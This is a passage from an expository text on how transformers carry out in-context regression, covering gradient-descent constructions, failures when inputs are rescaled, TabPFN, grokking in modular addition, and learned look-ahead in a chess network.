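How could fixed weights carry out a regression? One answer came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They used linear attention, which omits the softmax, and put each example's input and outcome together in one token, (x, y). The query token is (x, 0). The layer's query and key matrices read only the x part of a token, while its value matrix reads only the y part and reverses its sign. The layer then adds this amount to the y entry of every token:

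−c Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x),

where c is a constant set by the weights.

Apart from the minus sign, this is the prediction of a linear model after one gradient step from zero, as in the previous section, where the learning rate determines c. The attention layer therefore subtracts the one-step prediction from each outcome. The example tokens now contain residuals, and the query token contains the negative of the prediction, so a final step reverses the sign.

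In the rent example, suppose the areas and rents of the six flats are given as deviations from their averages, 59 square metres and 5,100 yuan, and c is 0.001. The products of the deviations add up to 72,000. A flat of 50 square metres has an input of −9, so the layer changes its y entry from 0 to 648. Reversing the sign gives a predicted rent of 5,100 − 648 = 4,452 yuan, which lies on the line with slope 72 that one step of gradient descent reached earlier. The layer also changes the y entry for the flat of 48 square metres from −600 to 192, its residual from that line. A second layer with the same weights fits the residuals, which raises the slope to 81.2 and lowers the prediction for the 50-square-metre flat to 4,369 yuan, compared with 4,357 from least squares.

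A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems with 10 inputs and 10 examples. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the constructed ones, and the average of the two sets had the same loss as either. Changing the scale of the inputs also made the trained layer and gradient descent worse in the same way. This is very strong evidence that, for this model, training produces weights that implement gradient descent.

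The match with gradient descent weakens as the model becomes more like a standard transformer. Several linear-attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, and matched a variant of gradient descent that also rescales the inputs at each step. With softmax attention and layer normalization, the match was worse. If inputs and outcomes arrive as separate tokens, as in Garg's experiment, a layer must first copy each outcome into the same token as its input. The researchers saw signs of this copying in a two-layer model, which then performed as well as one gradient step. They proposed that in-context learning in language models works in a similar way, and called their trained transformers "mesa-optimizers", a term from AI safety for trained models that run their own optimization process.

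### Matching ridge regression and least squares

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues studied deeper transformers with softmax attention. They proved that a few layers can carry out a gradient step, or update a ridge regression to include one more example. They then trained a 16-layer model on problems with eight input variables. Of the several estimators they compared it with, least squares gave the closest predictions. With fewer than eight examples, when many sets of weights fit perfectly, the model agreed with the minimum-norm solution.

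They also added noise of variance σ² to the outcomes and drew the true weights with variance τ². The best possible prediction is then ridge regression with a penalty of σ²/τ². For each combination of σ² and τ² they tried, the ridge penalty that best described the transformer's predictions was σ²/τ². Smaller models behaved differently, with one-layer models closest to a single gradient step, though not very close, and models with two to four layers closest to ridge regression. Models with eight or more layers matched least squares.

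These comparisons are of outputs, and the outer regression would produce the same agreement in any sufficiently good model. To look inside the model, Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate quantities from the transformer's layers. The probes could recover the sums Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12, the order in which a program would compute them. They worked much worse on a control model whose task always used the same weights. This is suggestive, but a probe shows only that a layer contains information, not that the transformer uses it to make its prediction. The researchers called this evidence preliminary.

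### Changing the scale of the problem

Testing a transformer on prompts unlike those it was trained on can show whether it has learned a regression algorithm or only fits the training distribution well. For example, if every outcome in a prompt is multiplied by ten, the least squares prediction is also multiplied by ten. The same is true of ridge regression, Nadaraya–Watson and kernel ridge regression if their settings stay fixed. All four methods predict with a weighted sum of the outcomes, and the weights depend only on the inputs.

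Garg and colleagues found their model fairly robust in tests of this kind. With 40 examples, tripling the true weights raised the error from 0.0006 to 0.028, and tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58. The model also did well when the examples and the query came from different regions, so it was not simply looking up the nearest example.

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, used an easier problem and a larger shift. Their simplest functions are straight lines, a + bx, with no noise, so two examples determine the answer. They trained a 12-layer transformer with a, b and x drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, then tested it on wider ranges of a and b. The table gives the mean squared errors.

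| Method | Range 1 (training) | Range 2 | Range 3 | Range 5 | Range 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Nadaraya–Watson | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
| Kernel ridge, polynomial kernel | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors of the two kernel methods grow about a hundredfold between the first column and the last. Multiplying the outcomes by ten multiplies squared error by a hundred, so these errors hardly change relative to the size of the outcomes. The transformer's error grows by a factor of three million. At a range of 10, it is about 65% of the error from always answering zero. Models trained on polynomials of degree 2 to 6 failed in much the same way.

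The failure does not require larger numbers, since a transformer trained on inputs between 0 and 1 also did badly on inputs between −1 and 0. Least squares is not limited to a particular range of inputs, so these transformers did not learn it as a general procedure. Their training did not require this, because the loss measures errors only on prompts from the training distribution.

### Bounded outputs and concentrated attention

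Naim and colleagues trace the failure to two parts of the architecture. The first is the normalization step just before the output. It rescales the final vector of 256 numbers to a length of at most √256 = 16, then applies a trained scale and shift. The output layer multiplies the result by fixed weights, so no prediction can exceed some bound B in absolute value. A line that isn't flat has no such bound. As the query moves far outside the training range, the model's predictions level off at fixed values while the true line continues.

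This proves that such a transformer cannot do linear regression on every possible input. But it does not explain most of the errors in the table, because a transformer trained without the final normalization did just as badly, with an error of 36 at a range of 10. That model's predictions also grew too slowly when all the outcomes in a prompt were multiplied by a constant. The network was therefore not computing a correct regression that the bound then distorted.

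The second part is attention. If one example's score exceeds every other score by at least Δ, its share of the attention is at least 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)), where n is the number of positions. With 40 positions, that minimum is 16% for a gap of 2 and 91% for a gap of 6. When the query came from a range nine times wider than in training, the first layer's heads put nearly all their weight on an average of about 1.8 positions. A model that attends to so few positions may be unable to adapt to the prompt.

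The evidence for this second explanation is weaker. The researchers measured the concentration while moving the query, whereas the errors in the table come from changing the coefficients. Two points are enough to determine a noiseless line, and different heads can read different points. Flattening the attention weights, either after training or throughout it, did not help. Models with linear or sparse attention failed too. Concentration accompanies the failure in at least one setting, but may not cause it.

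With broader training, the problem appears only at larger ranges, but accuracy at the original range falls. A transformer trained on inputs and coefficients between −5 and 5 had an error of 0.03 at a range of 5, rising to 1.61 at 10. At the original range its error was 0.01, about a thousand times that of the narrowly trained model. Rescaling the outcomes in each prompt before they enter the model, then undoing the rescaling afterwards, also helped at large scales but raised the error at the original scale to 0.10.

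### Numerical precision and adversarial prompts

Gradient descent gets more precise with more steps, and a transformer running it should too. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained transformers with up to 64 layers on noiseless problems with five unknowns and 20 equations. The squared error stopped improving at around 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers. Gradient descent reduces the error to about 10⁻¹⁴, the limit of the computer's arithmetic. Multiplying the targets by ten made a 12-layer transformer's squared error about 10⁸ times larger, although the change of scale alone would make it only 100 times larger.

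The researchers trace part of the imprecision to multiplication, which each step of gradient descent requires. An eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply pairs of numbers still had a squared error of about 10⁻⁶, and they prove that a single softmax attention layer cannot square its inputs exactly. Linear attention can multiply exactly. With a special training procedure, a three-layer linear-attention model learned one accurate step of gradient descent, which they could then apply repeatedly. In most statistical work, noise is large enough to make an error of 10⁻⁸ negligible, so the plateau matters mainly as evidence about the algorithm.

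Adversarial prompts offer another way to test which algorithm a transformer runs. An attacker changes one or more examples in a prompt so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. This is easy with one-step gradient descent, because the prediction is a sum with one term per example, so the attacker can solve for the outcome that produces the desired total. Least squares has the same weakness. If a transformer runs one of these algorithms, an attack designed for that algorithm should also work on the transformer.

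Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, found that transformers often do not respond to adversarial prompts as gradient descent or least squares would. Attacks computed for one gradient step worked on a trained linear-attention layer, as expected. They also raised the errors of standard transformers, but did not produce the intended answers. Attacks on least squares affected some transformers in a similar way, while attacks designed for transformers made their predictions differ widely from those of least squares. Attacks transferred well between small transformers that differed only in their random starting weights, but poorly between large ones. The large models had therefore learned procedures that agree on ordinary prompts but disagree on adversarial ones. Von Oswald, a main proponent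 of the gradient-descent account, helped to establish this limit on it.

### Being able to represent an algorithm

Mathematical results about transformers as regressors have become stronger. In *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026) construct a transformer that estimates smooth functions of unknown form from n examples in the prompt. It gives more weight to examples near the query and fits a polynomial to them by gradient descent, much as the local linear method of the previous section fits a line. If the function has one input and its slope changes at a bounded rate, the squared error falls in proportion to n^(−4/5), so ten times as many examples reduce it by a factor of 6.3. No estimator can guarantee a faster rate for all such functions. The transformer's parameter count only needs to grow like the logarithm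 of n.

This does not contradict the experiments of Naim and colleagues. The theorem covers new functions from the same distribution as the training functions, not functions on a larger scale. It also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest possible loss on the training prompts, and Ching and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent would find them. Even a transformer that reached the lowest loss might not use the constructed algorithm, because other weights could predict equally well on the same distribution. But if a transformer fails at the task, a proof that good weights exist rules out the explanation that the architecture is too weak.

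### How many different tasks training needs

A transformer trained on only a few regression functions can do well by identifying which one a prompt comes from. If it is trained on enough different functions, it has to estimate a new one. In 2023, Allan Raventós, Mansheej Paul and colleagues looked for the change from the first behaviour to the second. They used linear functions with eight inputs, noisy outcomes and up to 16 examples per prompt, and varied the number of distinct weight vectors in training from a handful to about a million.

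They compared each trained transformer with two estimators. One knows the list of training tasks, w₁ to w_M, and averages their predictions, giving task m a weight proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − wₘ·xᵢ)² / 2σ²).

This is the best possible method if every new task comes from the list. The other is ridge regression, which is best if tasks come from the full Gaussian distribution. For example, suppose that there is one input, that training used only the slopes 1 and 3, and that a new prompt contains examples with x = 1 and y = 5. The first estimator never predicts more than 3 at x = 1, however many examples it gets. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 predicts about 4.5 after ten examples and approaches 5 as the number of examples grows.

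With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the estimator that uses the list of training tasks, and failed on new ones. Beyond a threshold of roughly 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) tasks, they behaved like ridge regression and generalized to new tasks. This was surprising because the list was still finite, so the estimator that uses it would have achieved a lower training loss. Garg and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their noiseless problems with 20 inputs, where 1,000 distinct functions were enough for some in-context learning and 10,000 for nearly the full performance.

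Training on more tasks does not always help a model with test tasks that differ from the training tasks. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived the exact error of a simplified linear-attention model when the training and test tasks vary in different directions. Additional training tasks reduce the error if the test tasks lie along directions in which the training tasks vary strongly, but can increase it if those directions are rare in training, because the model adapts more closely to a distribution that does not fit the test. Their measure of the mismatch also predicted the errors of standard transformers trained on linear regression. The number of training tasks, which Raventós and colleagues studied, therefore only partly explains how well a model does on new tasks.

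### TabPFN

TabPFN, a product developed by Frank Hutter's group in Freiburg and later by the company Prior Labs, applies this training method to ordinary tables. It is a transformer whose prompt contains a table's labelled rows and the rows to predict. Its developers pretrain it on millions of synthetic tables, each generated by a different random process. It can then predict new rows of a real table in a single run, with no further training. For a numerical outcome, it returns probabilities for many small intervals, so it estimates the outcome's whole distribution as well as its average.

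The first version of TabPFN, from 2022, handled about 1,000 rows. The second, published in *Nature* in January 2025, handled 10,000. Its developers reported that on classification tasks it did better in 2.8 seconds than an ensemble of strong conventional methods tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, extended the range to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. According to its developers, it beat XGBoost with default settings on every small or medium-sized classification data set in their comparison, and on 85% of the larger regression data sets.

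TabPFN is an estimator, like least squares, but it learned its estimation rule in training instead of being given a formula. *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers by Rezaee (2026), attributes the model's assumptions about data mainly to its synthetic training tables, whereas a convolutional image network gets many of its assumptions from its architecture. In Bayesian terms, the process that generates the tables is a prior. The same prior is also useful for forecasting time series, with light preparation of the inputs.

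It therefore matters how well the prior matches the user's table. Naim and colleagues trained a transformer on simplified tasks in the style of TabPFN's, with ten inputs and small random networks as the true functions. Its error, as a share of the error from always answering zero, rose from 23% to 79% when the outcomes were ten times larger, and to 77% when the inputs covered three times the range. They did not test TabPFN itself, which standardizes outcomes and so avoids the simplest version of the problem with larger outcomes. Rescaling cannot help in the same way when a new row lies far outside the training rows. Tree methods such as XGBoost also extrapolate badly, so this weakness is mainly a reason to prefer linear regression or another explicit formula when the new cases will be unlike the old ones.

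TabPFN also needs much more memory and computation to make predictions than a fitted line does, because it has to process the training table. Prior Labs offers a tool that converts TabPFN's predictions for a given table into a small network or a set of trees. Like the small networks described earlier, TabPFN has no coefficients to interpret.

### Language models as numerical regressors

Ordinary language models can do numerical regression to some extent, even though they have not trained on prompts full of random regression problems. In 2024 Robert Vacareanu and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other models lists of inputs and outcomes written as text, followed by a new input. The best models often did as well as random forests or gradient boosting. On Friedman #2, a standard nonlinear test function, Claude 3 Opus beat both. The formula for that function is public, so a model might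 have recognized it, but the models also did well on functions the researchers had made up.

On real tables, a language model may also use what it learned about the subject in training. If the columns are named "floor area" and "rent", it can make a reasonable guess before seeing any examples. Aliakbar Nafar and colleagues separated the two sources of information by hiding or changing the column names and varying the number of examples. They concluded that language models both learn from the examples and use knowledge from training, and that the balance depends on the prompt. A regression program has only the examples, so a language model's advantage is largest when there are few of them.

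This agrees with the wider evidence up to 2026. Rezaee finds that language models are competitive with specialized methods on tabular data mainly when there are very few labelled examples. Even some of those results are uncertain, because Sebastian Bordt and colleagues showed that models had memorized parts of popular public data sets, so a model could give the right answer for a row without inferring anything from the prompt.

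When asked for a regression line, a current model with access to Python can also write and run code that calls a least-squares routine, then report an exact answer. Rezaee classifies this separately because the program, not the model, performs the regression. The distinction hardly matters to a user who wants a good forecast, but results obtained with code provide no evidence about whether a transformer's layers carry out a regression.

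### Does gradient descent describe in-context learning in language models?

In 2023 Damai Dai and colleagues argued that GPT models learn from a prompt by an implicit form of gradient descent. They pointed to the algebraic similarity between linear attention and a gradient update, and found that examples in the prompt changed a model's internal activity in much the same direction as fine-tuning on those examples did. Gilad Deutch and colleagues then repeated such comparisons with untrained transformers, which cannot learn from examples. The untrained models scored about as high on the similarity measures, so the measures were not detecting a learned algorithm.

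The order of the examples provides a more direct test. In von Oswald's construction, the prediction depends on a sum over the examples, so reordering them doesn't change it. Language models often change their answers when the examples are reordered. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with several forms of gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, an open language model, and found that the two differed in their sensitivity to order and in their effects on the model's output probabilities. Gradient descent that takes one example at a time also depends on order, so order sensitivity rules out the version that works in small linear models as an account of language models, but it doesn't rule out every version.

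In 2025, Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google showed that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a small change in the weights of its feed-forward part. For example, suppose that attention passes on 2 without the examples and 3 with them, and the next weight is 4. With the examples, the output is 3 × 4 = 12. Without them, changing the weight to 6 gives the same output, 2 × 6 = 12. This equivalence is exact and holds for any weights, including random ones. So although the result seems to support the older view, it cannot show that the change improves the fit to the examples, which is the purpose of gradient descent.

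Many prompts also require something other than estimating a function. Ching and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini five chess openings paired with landmarks, such as the French Defence with the Eiffel Tower, and then the moves of the Italian Game. It answered "Colosseum". The examples could only indicate which of the connections the model already knew the prompt was using, since five examples cannot teach a model where the Colosseum is. A regression fitted to random labels would learn nothing useful, but Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones barely reduced accuracy on many classification tasks.

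Research on the internals of language models points to the same conclusion. Some attention heads produce a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on an unrelated prompt can make the model perform that task. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found, across 12 language models, that disabling the heads that produce function vectors harmed learning from examples far more than disabling induction heads, which copy earlier patterns. The difference was greater in the larger models. This evidence comes mostly from tasks with words, such as translation or finding antonyms. How language models process long lists of unfamiliar numbers is much less clear, and they could be using something closer to a regression estimator.

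## A transformer trained on modular addition

Researchers can rarely say exactly what computation a trained transformer performs. One exception is a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Given two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, it must output (a + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 100 and 20 add up to 120, so the answer is 7.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The model has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden units in its feed-forward part. Each number is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7. The model is trained as a classifier. It gives a probability for each of the 113 possible answers, and training minimizes cross-entropy,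 as in multinomial logistic regression. It has about 227,000 weights, or almost 60 for each training example, which is more than enough to memorize the examples.

### Grokking

The model first memorizes the training pairs, quickly reaching 100% accuracy on them, while its accuracy on the other pairs stays low. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy also rises to nearly 100%. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported this long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, which researchers call grokking.

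Grokking depends on regularization and the amount of training data. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, much as a ridge penalty does. Without weight decay or some other regularization, their transformers never generalized. With enough training pairs, the delay disappears and the training and test losses fall together.

### Addition by rotation

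Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained model adds. It places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so sums that differ by a multiple of the modulus land at the same place on the circle, as modular addition requires.

The model uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, so adding 1 to a moves it k/113 of a turn. The main model uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa) for each of them. The attention and feed-forward parts then combine the two inputs according to the identities

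cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

For a fixed c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step is linear in the features. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.

Take a = 100, b = 20 and k = 14. Since 14 × 100 = 1,400 leaves a remainder of 44 after division by 113, the number 100 is 44/113 of the way round the circle, at 140.2°. Similarly, 20 is at 172.0°. Their cosines are −0.768 and −0.990, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.139. The first identity gives 0.761 − 0.089 = 0.672 for the cosine of the sum, and the second gives −0.634 − 0.106 = −0.741 for its sine. These are the cosine and sine of 312.2°, the position of 7.

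One frequency gives the right answer only by a narrow margin. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the problem with a circle on which consecutive numbers are neighbours, so that if the answer is 13, then 12 and 14 also get high scores. At frequency 14, the neighbours of 7 are 15 and 112, and both score 0.998. The other frequencies put different numbers next to 7, so adding up the scores separates the answers. If all five frequencies count equally, the closest rivals are 23 and 104, which score the same:

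| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

Nanda and colleagues checked whether the proposed algorithm accounts for the network's outputs, since the waves in its weights could be a by-product of training that has little to do with its answers. They used ordinary least squares to fit the model's roughly 1.4 million scores, with one coefficient for each of the five cosine terms. The fit explained 95% of the variance. Replacing the real scores with the fitted ones reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the simplified formula did the task better than the network itself.

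They also removed parts of the computation, a method called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. The scores depend on the hidden units almost entirely through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing those directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

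The account is less complete for individual hidden units. A formula with a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 units, but it fit the other 79 less well. Replacing the 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues used the same tools to study what happens before test accuracy rises, measuring how well the model did at each stage with only its five final frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the model memorized the training answers, and the five frequencies played no part. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it developed the rotation algorithm, although test accuracy hardly changed. From then until about 14,000 passes, test accuracy rose suddenly because weight decay removed the memorized answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm on new pairs.

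### Clocks, pizzas and logarithms

Other networks trained on the same task can add differently. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named the method above the "clock" and found an alternative they called the "pizza". *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that a clock computes the sum of the two angles, which requires multiplying features of a by features of b. A pizza starts by adding the two points on the circle as vectors, which is a linear step.

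In the example, the points for 100 and 20 are (−0.768, 0.640) and (−0.990, 0.139). Their sum, (−1.758, 0.779), points halfway between them, at 156.1°. Doubling that angle gives 312.2°, the same result as before. The pizza algorithm works poorly when two points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because they almost cancel and leave a vector too short to be of much use. The model then has to rely on its other frequencies. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several algorithms in parallel.

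A network can add this way without attention. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a two-layer ReLU network can add modulo any odd prime if its weights are suitable cosines. Each hidden unit adds a wave in a to a wave in b, each with a random shift, and sets negative totals to zero. For each possible answer c, it weights the result by a third wave in c, whose shift is the sum of the first two shifts, and adds this to the answer's score. The terms that depend on the random shifts cancel when averaged over many units, leaving a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). The probability of a correct prediction approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

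The random starting weights influence which frequencies a network learns to use. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes this as a lottery, in which some frequencies start with an advantage and come to dominate during training. Two networks trained on the same data with the same objective can therefore compute the same table with different features. Similar waves appear in large language models doing arithmetic, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes, but those models are far harder to analyze.

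*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 turns the problem into addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 modulo 113. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies stand out, and the clock algorithm used for addition becomes visible. With the numbers in their usual order, networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier method.

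### Why generalization comes late

A leading explanation of grokking is that a network starts training in the lazy regime, where it behaves like a kernel regression, and learns features only later. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues tested this in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) by changing the scale of a network's output. As in the lazy-training experiments described earlier, a larger scale keeps the weights closer to their starting values. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, increasing the scale lengthened the delay before the network generalized, while reducing it shortened the delay until it had almost vanished.

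A kernel fixed at the start does badly on this task. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so the kernel can detect only whether two pairs have the same number in the same position. The pairs (3, 5) and (4, 4) both add up to 8, but the kernel treats them as no more alike than (3, 5) and (20, 71). The training pairs most similar to (3, 5) have a 3 in first place or a 5 in second place, and none of them has the same answer as (3, 5). They can help only by ruling answers out, which takes many examples.

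In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) used this symmetry to prove that a kernel method that treats all labels alike needs at least some fixed fraction of all the pairs to generalize, however large the modulus p is. A two-layer network that fits the training pairs with suitably small weights can generalize from a fraction that shrinks as p grows, roughly in proportion to 1/p^(1/3) when it is trained as a classifier. The theorem does not establish that 30% of the pairs is too few for a kernel when p is 113. But Mohamadi and colleagues also measured the neural tangent kernel during training, and found that it barely changed until the network had fitted the training pairs, then changed drastically.

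The role of weight decay is less settled. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe a competition between a part of the network that memorizes and a part that generalizes, in which weight decay causes the second to win. That fits the three stages that Nanda and colleagues observed. However, Kumar and colleagues found grokking in a small network trained on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and its weights grew during training. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that grokking tends to happen later and less sharply without weight decay. Weight decay probably speeds up the move to feature learning in many networks, but grokking can happen without it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still considers the causal role of weight size unclear.

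### Is the model only a function approximator?

The modular addition model helps settle part of a dispute about what "fitting a function" implies. In *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*, Davis (2024), who views deep learning as curve-fitting, objects to comparing training to breeding an animal. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who had warned that training a network on a loss function does not give it an internal representation of that loss that it would keep pursuing in new situations.

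Davis agrees, but thinks this is a strange thing to expect. A line fitted by least squares consists of a slope and an intercept, and does not contain the squared error. The loss determines how the line responds to the data, and Davis sees no reason why a network should be different. He does not rule out that a network could contain an agent, but thinks it more likely that someone would deliberately build an agent using networks as components, as the designers of the game-playing program AlphaZero did by combining a network with a separate search program. He later added that people should think about how a model's outputs interpolate its training data.

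Several comments on Davis's post concern what this description leaves out. One commenter pointed out that a function has to be computed somehow, and that some ways of computing it may involve search. Looking ahead is so useful in chess, for instance, that it would be surprising if a network trained to play well didn't do it. Another commenter granted that a perfectly trained network would act as if it were minimizing its loss on the training distribution. But that is little guide to its behaviour elsewhere, which was Yudkowsky's concern. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that calling something "just" a function proves too much, because every program is a function.

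The addition model is evidence for Davis's view of the loss function. Researchers examined its weights closely and found sines and cosines of the inputs, but nothing that represents cross-entropy. One cannot infer from the training objective that the model has the goal of reducing its loss.

However, Davis also writes that for such networks "the model is the dataset", and this example is evidence against that claim. The model answers the same 3,830 training pairs correctly after 1,400 passes and after 14,000. It gets most of the other 8,900 or so pairs wrong at the earlier point, but almost all of them right by the later one. The data and the objective were the same throughout, so they cannot by themselves explain the difference. To predict the model's answers to new pairs, we need to know which computation it has learned.

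The claim that a network interpolates is uninformative until someone specifies the features in which it does so. In terms of the raw tokens, the training pairs closest to a new pair all have answers that are wrong for the new pair. They become useful only after training has placed the numbers on circles.

The model applies one fixed formula to every pair of numbers and never compares alternatives, so the example does not show that networks contain agents, or even that they search. Networks that play chess provide better evidence.

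### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It turns a position into a probability for every legal move in a single run, and it plays this way at a Lichess rating above 2,600.

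The network's training objective is a form of regression. The developers used a cross-entropy loss to train the network to match how often an earlier version of Leela had visited each move while searching many positions. The network could in principle have learned to do this from superficial patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once.

To test whether the network looks ahead, Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

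They tested this by making a small change to each position, chosen to alter Leela's preferred move but hardly affect the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing its internal numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential remaining square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

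One attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight between those two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million weights in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Blocking all the head's other weights together had a much smaller effect.

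They also trained a probe to read the third move from the network's internal numbers. It identified the square where that move lands in 92% of cases, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The interventions show that the network uses this information, whereas the previous section's probes for least-squares weights did not show whether the transformer used what they found.

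This is good evidence of look-ahead, but it has limits. The researchers chose difficult puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. They did not identify the exact algorithm, and they studied only one line of play in each position, whereas search usually means comparing several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network processes more than one line, and positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

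So a network can look ahead internally even if its developers trained it only to match targets in a data set. Davis's point about the loss still holds, because the researchers found information about future chess moves, not about cross-entropy.

The look-ahead doesn't always determine the move, either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that the same network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer had the correct move but the final output did not. Signs of look-ahead were still present, and in 97% of these puzzles the network's estimate of the winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. The late layers tended to favour safer moves over sacrifices and attacks. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter this tendency, it solved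 71.7% of the puzzles.

The training objective does not explain these mistakes, since the network learned to imitate search results that would have put almost all the weight on the correct move. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that safe play is sensible in most training positions, and that the network also plays safe in rare positions where this is wrong. Knowing the network's objective, or even that it looks ahead, would not have been enough to predict these moves.

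## Language models trained to predict the next token

A base model has a much broader task than the addition and chess networks, because it must predict the next token of any text its developers can collect. Its training objective is still a regression objective, and its last layer is a standard regression model. These similarities help explain why base models tend to be well calibrated, but they explain much less about how the models respond to unusual prompts or what they can compute by generating many tokens.

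### Text as regression data

In statistical terms, the input X is the text so far and the outcome Y is the next token. "The cat sat on the sofa" therefore contains several training examples: "cat" is the outcome after "The", "sat" is the outcome after "The cat", and so on. The regression function gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary for each context, and the loss is cross-entropy. For a text with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the total loss is

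−log p(y₁) − log p(y₂ | y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so the total loss is minus the log of that probability. Training the model to predict single tokens therefore also fits it to the distribution of entire texts.

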